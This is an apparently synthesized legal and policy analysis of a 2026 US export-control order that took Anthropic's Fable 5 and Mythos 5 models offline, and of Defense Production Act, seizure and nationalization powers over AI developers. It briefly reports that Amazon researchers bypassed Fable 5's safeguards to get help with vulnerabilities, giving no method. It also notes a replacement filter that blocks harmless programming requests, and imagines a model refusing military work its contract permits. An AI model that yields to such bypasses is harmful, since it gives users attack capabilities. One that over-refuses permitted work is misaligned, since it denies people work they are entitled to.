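The voluntary review gives American officials no power to stop a release, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to stop access to two of Anthropic's models. It told the company to get an export license before any foreign person used them, and Anthropic turned them off worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

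### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of organizations for defensive security work in a program called Project Glasswing, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

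The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a license, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic disabled both models by midnight. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

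| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Opens to the public | Opens to a few partners |
| June 12 | License required for foreign persons; off for everyone | The same |
| June 26 | Still off | License requirement dropped for named organizations |
| June 30 | License requirement withdrawn | The same |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back for approved US organizations, with talks continuing about other partners |

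In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick exempted the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he announced that the department had withdrawn the June 12 controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

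Anthropic made several promises in the meantime. By Lutnick's account, it agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published a more specific list:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help with the tests.
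- It will tell the government about significant safeguard failures and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Other agencies have to offer land or money to get some of these promises. Anthropic's announcement sets no penalty for breaking them, and terms such as "significant" leave a lot of room for interpretation. But the Commerce Department can send another letter, and that may do more than a contract clause to make the company keep its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

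The dispute also left customers with a slightly less useful model when they regained access. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the service passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

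Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A new user typically supplies an email address, and the company can see roughly where the connection comes from. But the R Street Institute pointed out that anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Even accurate locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

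Even a passport check would have misclassified some users, because the export regulations broadly define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Brazilian engineer in San Francisco counts as foreign on a work visa but not with a green card. Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality.

Business customers made the problem harder. Many connect their own software to Anthropic's models through a programming interface, and Anthropic may see only the company's account, not the employee or customer behind each request. Some of this software switches to the newest model automatically, so a firm could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every such connection and consider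 blocking or rerouting it.

A developer could comply with the nationality rule by identifying its customers, as banks do, if it had months to prepare and was willing to lose customers who refused. The R Street Institute considers compliance "completely impossible", which was true on a Friday evening but not in general. The department could also have written a more workable rule. In the second letter, Lutnick cleared whole organizations together with their foreign staff, so Anthropic did not have to sort the individuals inside them. The department could have done this in the first letter, at least for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic already knew.

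Willful violations of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a developer ordered to restrict access to a model will block more people than the order requires rather than risk blocking too few. An official who wants a narrow restriction therefore has to write one that the developer can apply the same day. Customers can prepare for a cutoff through their contracts with the developer, which can name an older model as a fallback, require the developer to keep it available, and specify who bears the loss if a government cuts off the main model.

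### The letter and the law it cited

An "is informed" letter tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one without public notice or comment, and the requirement applies immediately. The bureau has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Issuing a letter also takes fewer steps inside the government than deciding on a license application, which three other departments usually review. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee in July that a letter does not need those departments' formal approval and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore impose the license requirement alone, although an application for a license would usually involve four. In the end, Anthropic got its models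 back through negotiation and two more decisions by Lutnick.

He cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believe the same section requires.

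The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5's reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the letter covered every foreign person in every country, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the provision so broadly. The department could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London, but that argument would justify cutting off everyone, because the officer could also claim to be American.

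Both provisions depend on the model being something export law controls. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a weapon or software. The letter did not identify the other item. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the department had applied technology controls to a model as such, as distinct from the weights or source code behind it. Lutnick did not rely on the Biden-era control on model weights, which was then still in the regulations.

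Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method, in which the bureau could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary classification for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a license, and the bureau would find it harder to single out one company.

### Weights, outputs and remote access

The strength of the legal argument depends on which of three things the department might have been controlling. Three days after the shutdown, law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished them in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and judged the department's authority at least plausible. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, expresses much more doubt about that authority.

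The case for control is strongest for model weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself. Sending them to a server abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Showing them to a foreign employee in California could be a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the employee's home country even though nothing crosses a border. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree on this.

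Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not have affected them. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's own foreign researchers. The department had its best legal argument against them, but they included some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. Lutnick evidently came to see this problem, since the second letter restored those employees' access to Mythos 5.

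Rozenshtein argues that if a model writes working code for a cyberattack, that output might itself count as technology under the export regulations, because it could be information necessary to develop or use attack software that the regulations already control. The developer clearly releases the output to the user, so the Commerce Department would not have to prove that the user received the model.

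This theory supports only a narrow order, because ordinary answers, such as a translated email, are not technology for a cyberattack. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the department would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The letter required a license for the models, and the Harvard essay adds that it did not mention outputs or name any controlled item that outputs might help to build. The bureau has also held that potential access to technology is not a release on its own, and an answer the model has not yet written gives at most potential access.

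**Remote access.** The theory that remote access counts as an export is the weakest of the three, and the order needed it to cover ordinary users. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the established position in terms that closely fit Fable 5. A company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

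The department's best reply is that enough access to a model can amount to a partial copy through distillation, in which a developer asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. By the same logic, the essay argues, a conversation with a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is more convincing as a reading of the rule than as a description of the danger, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities by questioning them.

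Anthropic might have had another defense, because the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely among the public. But this defense would have been awkward to combine with the argument about release, because the company would have had to claim both that it had published Fable 5 to the world and that no user had ever received it.

Sanctions law would not have given the government a clearly better basis for stopping access. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the underlying statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

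Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since he also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The letter was still secret when he wrote, so he had to guess at the department's reasoning. The published text favors the essay, because Lutnick chose the broadest target and gave no reasons that would support a narrower one. Rozenshtein's view still matters for the next case, because a letter that named particular outputs, the controlled software they help to build and the evidence that safeguards had failed would be much harder to challenge.

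### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help with software vulnerabilities. Amazon had little reason to want the model shut down, since it was an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers.

The administration considered the failure serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed "recklessness" in the company's response, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He testified that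 the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment.

Anthropic considered the failure minor. On the day of the order, it objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the model had found were simple and already known. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company warned that if a narrow failure justified recalling a model, developers could release almost nothing, because no one yet knows how to make perfect safeguards.

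Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

These tests are the most detailed public evidence, and they make it hard to see why the department restricted Fable 5 alone. One model that matched it, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so American export law could not keep foreigners from using it. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a great deal at stake, and the tests measure only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from that model's more dangerous abilities. A government that knew how capable Mythos 5 was might reasonably have worried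 that a better attacker could get further with the same method.

Anthropic's bad relations with the administration influenced reactions to the new order. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain-risk designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called it "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration favored selling advanced chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but it makes the missing evidence more important.

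The government has not published its assessment of the risk, the names in the annex or the test it applied before lifting the controls. The government and Anthropic also contradict each other on whether officials asked the company to fix or withdraw the model and gave it a fair chance to do so. The House members asked about this in their letter, along with whether the department had measured other models against the same standard and who in the administration could restore access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* concluded that the second letter did little to settle the deeper questions about using export controls this way.

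Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The company wanted Congress to create that power, with published criteria and a fair procedure. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review.

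### A lawsuit without a ruling and a bill without a Senate vote

A customer challenged the directive in court, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and had restricted protected informational materials.

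Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the judge never ruled on these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

An order like this one can end before a court has time to act. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation in March, it got an injunction in 17 days, which is fast. If it had sued on June 12 and the court had moved just as quickly, the injunction would have come on June 29, one day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. A developer that expects to settle within weeks has little reason to sue the officials it is negotiating with. The department can therefore use a legally doubtful power several times before a judge rules on it.

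Congress had already considered giving the bureau a clearer power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's definition of remote access, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), seems broad enough to cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses a server in Virginia.

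The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they could not buy. In the House debate, Mike Lawler, who wrote the bill, called remote access a loophole because existing controls did not apply to it. Opponents of the June order can quote him against the department. But courts often give little weight to one chamber's view of an older law, and another supporter of the bill said only that the older law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

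The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

In November the bureau restricted remote use of advanced chips without waiting for the bill. It could do so because chips have to be shipped to a data center, and the bureau can attach a condition about remote customers to that shipment. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so there is no shipment to license. The bill would therefore add more to the government's power over models than to its power over chips, and would take away the best legal argument of a developer like Anthropic. The bill requires the department to brief congressional committees on planned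 regulations, but it sets no technical threshold for which models need a license and no deadline for restoring access.

### China's draft rules on AI exports

China proposed its own controls, with a different scope, on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalog of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

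Under China's export control catalog, a company needs a license to export a restricted technology and cannot export a prohibited one. A proposed revision would prohibit exports of, among other technologies, the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported. Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

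The draft separates the transfer of technology from the use of a service, as the American position did before June 12. This makes it easier to obey, because a developer knows when it installs a model in a foreign data center and does not have to learn each user's nationality. The Chinese government has also published its categories, which apply to every company, and can still change them before they take effect, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction from a private letter.

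The two governments were trying to prevent different things, however. The draft would help China keep valuable technology at home, but it would do little to stop a foreigner from using a Chinese model over the internet to plan a cyberattack, the kind of misuse that concerned the US government about Fable 5. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not restrict the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

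The difference affects countries that want to host foreign models. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a data center in Malaysia, but not to serve Malaysian customers from Shanghai. An American developer generally needs no license to do either with its own model unless it receives a letter requiring one.

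## Compelled contracts, seizure and nationalization

The Defense Production Act can sometimes force a developer to supply a model, whereas export controls can only stop it from offering one. The act lets the president require a private company to serve the government first, but the company keeps its property and managers. Nationalization transfers the company or its assets to public ownership, which requires a separate legal basis and far more money.

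### What the Defense Production Act can order

Title I of the act gives the government the power to compel work. In the mildest use of that power, an agency labels its contract a "rated order", and the supplier has to fill it before unrated ones. Agencies do this regularly, including for software and IT services, according to Rozenshtein. A rated order to Anthropic would give the Pentagon priority for a service the company already sells.

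A supplier also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If OpenAI needed more chips to fill a rated order, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, would have to put that work first. Commercial customers would wait and would have trouble suing over the delay. A section of the act quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone protects companies from damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order.

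The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of performing it. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers products the company does not make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who notes that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it does. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. Commerce Department regulations partly support his view, since they let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

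The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but has otherwise rarely used it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a set-aside reserves capacity for future government work, so it could reserve a fifth of a data center's capacity. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use, so it could cap the number of chips a company uses to train commercial models. A directive requires a company to take or avoid a specified action.

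Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a requirement for using Title I, but because the statute ties them to general distribution, an order to a single developer might not need them.

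| Power | Computing time | A copy of the weights | Retraining with fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting government orders first | Yes, if the company already sells it | Only if the company already supplies copies | No |
| Requiring a company to accept a contract | Probably | Doubtful if the company sells only online access | Doubtful, because the result is a new product |
| Allocating materials, services and facilities | Yes, including capacity reserved in advance | Arguable but untested | Arguable, but weaker than for an existing product |

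The act's definition of materials includes products and some technical information, which helps a government that wants a model's weights. But most closed developers sell access to a model and do not normally supply copies of its weights. Anthropic is more exposed to such a demand than a developer that serves every customer from its own servers, because it has already delivered a version of Claude for Pentagon systems. It could argue that it placed that version with approved cloud providers under a license, and that giving officials the weights to use as they liked would be a different transaction.

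Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

### In force until December 11, 2026

Most of the act, including Title I, will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Congress moved the end date from September 30 with a one-sentence clause in a stopgap spending law, which appears in the Congressional Record on GovInfo. The House cleared that law by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

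Congress renewed the act for five years in 2014 and six years in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, but the latest renewal lasts about ten weeks. The act also lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025. A lapse prevents new compulsory orders, but Haynes Boone points to a provision that keeps earlier contracts in effect. An official who expects a lapse therefore has a reason to place orders before it begins.

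A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The new limit would probably not protect AI developers much, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency, but he would at least have to do so publicly before issuing an order.

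The Trump administration has recently used the Defense Production Act mostly to pay companies. Title III of the act allows loans, purchases and subsidies, and Congress provided $1 billion for these in 2025. In October 2026 the Energy Department committed $42 million to a gas pipeline and up to $50 million to power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The president has formally determined that transformers and transmission lines are essential to national defense, so the same fund could support the grid connections that data centers need.

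Compulsory orders for energy may also become more common. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets out how the department will handle priority and allocation orders. The rule does not concern AI, but officials could use a priority order to send a gas turbine to a power plant ahead of a data center that had ordered it first.

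Few people seem to know the act's limits. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute quotes a retired congressman with long defense experience who thought "virtually no one, including me, really understands" it.

### Would the threat against Anthropic have held?

In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models and threatened, among other things, to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Biden's earlier order to AI developers relied only on the act's power to gather information, while Hegseth's threat apparently relied on Title I. Anthropic refused his terms, the Pentagon never issued an order, and no court has ruled on whether it could have issued one.

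Before the deadline, Rozenshtein argued that the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. It might have wanted Claude without the contractual bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the terms. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions were part of the service and that it did not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the act, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. Anthropic had also weakened its position by giving the Pentagon looser terms than other customers, which made the restrictions look negotiable.

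Even if the Pentagon had won on that point, it might not have gotten what it wanted, because Claude's training makes it refuse some requests whatever the contract allows. jhallard imagines the military receiving the latest model without contractual limits and then finding that it refuses to help with automated targeting. The government would then demand that the model be retrained.

An order to retrain would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could reply that the act defines services to include the development of critical technology. But courts have become skeptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein also compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock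 iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, and the Pentagon would have had a stronger statute.

Anthropic could also have claimed that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech. If training a model involves editorial choices, the government would be making the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The claim would be weaker against an order to provide computing time, which does not change the model's output.

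A compelled contract to retrain a model can also be hard to enforce, because nobody can fully specify how the model should behave in the way a steel contract specifies grade and weight. jhallard imagines Anthropic arguing that the link between a model's intelligence and its safety training is too poorly understood for the government to define the product. A court might then struggle to decide whether a slow or disappointing result came from disobedience or from the limits of the science.

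Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Baker has observed that such a power can get results without being used. In this case it did not, and the Pentagon turned to the supply-chain-risk designation.

Rozenshtein found it difficult to reconcile that designation with the threat of a compulsory order, because the designation treats a supplier as too dangerous to use, while the order treats it as essential. Both could be true of Anthropic, since a supplier the military cannot replace can do more harm. But using both measures would have given the company good evidence in court. Claude was hardly essential if the Pentagon could remove it within six months, and if it was essential, removing it would itself harm national security.

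### Why the president cannot simply seize a developer

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to do this. The Court held that his role as commander in chief did not let him seize private property at home to keep production going.

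Congress had passed two laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. One was the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire the next year. The other was in the 1948 draft law, and a version of it survives in the Military Selective Service Act. If a company refuses to prioritize certain military orders, the president may take over and operate its plant.

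That surviving law is a poor fit for AI. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Online access to a model is a service, and Claude is a commercial product. A government lawyer might argue that a military version delivered on a server is an article, but a judge would probably want clearer statutory language before letting the government seize an entire developer on that basis. A separate military procurement law allows similar seizures in time of war or when war is imminent, but lawyers would first argue over whether an undeclared war counts.

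Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI developer today would have to explain why Congress had let the general requisition power expire and kept only narrow ones. The president could correctly argue that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI developer, but the Court in *Youngstown* did not treat an emergency as a substitute for a statute.

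The government can take a data center building more easily than it can take a company. If Congress has authorized an agency to acquire property and provided the money, the government can file a declaration in court, deposit its estimated compensation and receive title the same day. The owner can dispute the price afterward. But this procedure covers land and buildings, not the chips inside, which often belong to a different company.

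### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, normally the market value on the date of the taking. This includes property it seizes temporarily. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government compensate the Pewee Coal Company for losses from the wartime operation of its mine, even though the company's own managers had kept running it. Trade secrets can count as property, so taking a copy of a model's weights could require payment even if the developer kept the original.

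Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day, the Associated Press reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year, which covers most defense spending but not military construction or nuclear weapons programs. Buying all of Anthropic at its first-day value would cost as much as nearly 20 months of funding at that level.

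| What the government pays for | Approximate cost | Compared with the annual defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $1,750 billion | 163 percent |
| Half of its shares | $875 billion | 82 percent |
| A data center like Abilene, at Epoch AI's estimate | $31 billion | 3 percent |
| A contract like the Pentagon's 2025 agreement | Up to $0.2 billion over two years | 0.02 percent |

Officials could not lawfully reduce the compensation the government owes by threatening the company until its shares fell and then seizing it. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's plan to take the property. But it would be difficult to prove what caused the fall, because AI shares rise and fall for many other reasons.

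The Constitution also bars spending without an appropriation from Congress. Justice William Douglas relied on this in the steel case, reasoning that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorize one. The money now available for the Defense Production Act is tiny compared with the value of a company like Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service reports that the act's fund may carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year, about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's first-day value. Even the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for the act in fiscal 2027 would cover less than 2 percent of that value. The current stopgap law also generally bars the Pentagon from using its temporary funding to start projects that had no funding the year before.

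A permanent appropriation covers court judgments against the government, so the owners might eventually collect without a new vote in Congress. But a president who used it to buy a company for $1.75 trillion would be making one of the largest spending decisions in American history without its approval, and judges would probably weigh that against him. Congress could spread the cost over time by paying in government bonds, as Britain did when it nationalized coal and railways in the 1940s.

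### Events that could transfer control

A public body could gain control of a data center or a developer after any of five events. Most lead to temporary management, and some transfer nothing unless a contract or statute already provides for it.

| Event | Who decides | How fast | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract default | The public party, then a court or arbitrator if the company objects | After the cure period, often 30 days or more | The operator fixes the failure or a permanent successor takes over |
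| Insolvency | A bankruptcy judge | Weeks for an urgent sale, months or years for a full reorganization | The government sells its shares or the assets |
| Emergency declaration | The president | The same day, if a statute lets him take control | The president ends the takeover, or the legal basis for it expires |
| Court order | A judge | Days for a temporary order, months for a final one | The judge lifts the order |
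| Statute | Congress and the president | Days in a crisis, otherwise months or years | On the date in the statute or through a later law |

A default gives the government control only if the contract has a step-in clause, and then only over the assets it covers.

In an American bankruptcy, the existing managers usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision. The government gains control by lending the money that keeps the company operating or by financing a buyer. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and by July 10 a new company, about 61 percent owned by the US Treasury, had bought its best assets. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013. Rescue financing may be the most practical way to gain control of a developer, because a company that has run out of money has less bargaining power than the government. jhallard notes that frontier developers had signed computing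 contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, assuming they could keep raising money. If investors stopped funding them, the government could offer loan guarantees in return for board seats.

Under the National Emergencies Act, declaring an emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, and he must specify which ones. The declaration does not itself transfer anything, and it ends after a year unless he renews it. A contract could make a declared emergency the trigger for priority access or a public operator. The company should then ask for a narrow definition of emergency, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time, most of them concerning foreign sanctions.

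A judge can put a receiver in charge of a company, usually at the request of a creditor, a shareholder or a regulator. The receiver answers to the court, so the government may not get the decisions it wants, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The federal government had statutory authority throughout its takeover of the railroads in the First World War. In August 1916, before the United States entered the war, Congress authorized the president to take control of transportation systems in wartime. By late 1917 freight was badly congested. President Wilson issued a proclamation on December 26, and the government took control of the railroads two days later. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as a single system, while the owners kept their shares and most employees kept their jobs.

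In March 1918, after the government had taken control of the railroads, Congress promised each company an annual sum based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and provided a $500 million fund. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. The government returned them on March 1, 1920, under another statute, which guaranteed the companies' income for six more months. Federal control had lasted 26 months and cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

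Wilson could act within two days because Congress had given him the power 16 months earlier, whereas Truman had no such law. Congress could likewise authorize the president in advance to take over an AI data center in a crisis, in a statute that set the grounds, the payment and the return date. The railroad payment formula would not work for a frontier developer, however. jhallard described these companies in early 2026 as far from profitable, so a three-year average of their earnings might give shareholders almost nothing, and a court could find that this fell short of just compensation.

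### Would seizure destroy the company?

Railroad workers had little reason to leave when the government took over the railroads, because the trains and the work stayed the same. AI researchers have more choice about whether to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment prevents the government from forcing them to keep working, and jhallard points out that many of the most important ones are already rich enough to quit.

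jhallard traces how coercion might ruin a developer. At first people just stop working late, and a model the government has ordered takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on safety, and the company has to reorganize their teams. Investors begin to worry that the government will take the company's technology, so it struggles to raise money and pay for computing. A government bailout brings security clearances and more reporting, which slow the work further. Eventually customers leave too, and the government controls a company that no longer makes frontier models.

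The seized model would also become outdated. jhallard expects it to fall behind other closed models within three months and perhaps behind models that hobbyists can run at home within a year. American developers led their Chinese competitors by about seven months in early 2026, so a developer that stopped improving its models would lose that lead in about seven months, or sooner if the lead had shrunk.

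This is a thought experiment by someone who knows the industry, and the events of 2026 support only part of it. jhallard expected a public fight with the government to frighten investors even before officials seized anything. Anthropic was in such a fight for much of the year, lost its Pentagon business and had to switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks, yet investors valued it at $1.75 trillion in November. They evidently did not expect a seizure. But Anthropic's researchers never had to build the model the Pentagon wanted, so we cannot tell from its experience whether they would have stayed to do it.

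Meta's experience is better evidence for the importance of staff. It had plenty of chips and used pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars to hire researchers from rivals, but in early 2026 jhallard judged that it had still not caught up with the leading American developers. If money and hardware were not enough for Meta, a government agency that pays less would probably struggle too.

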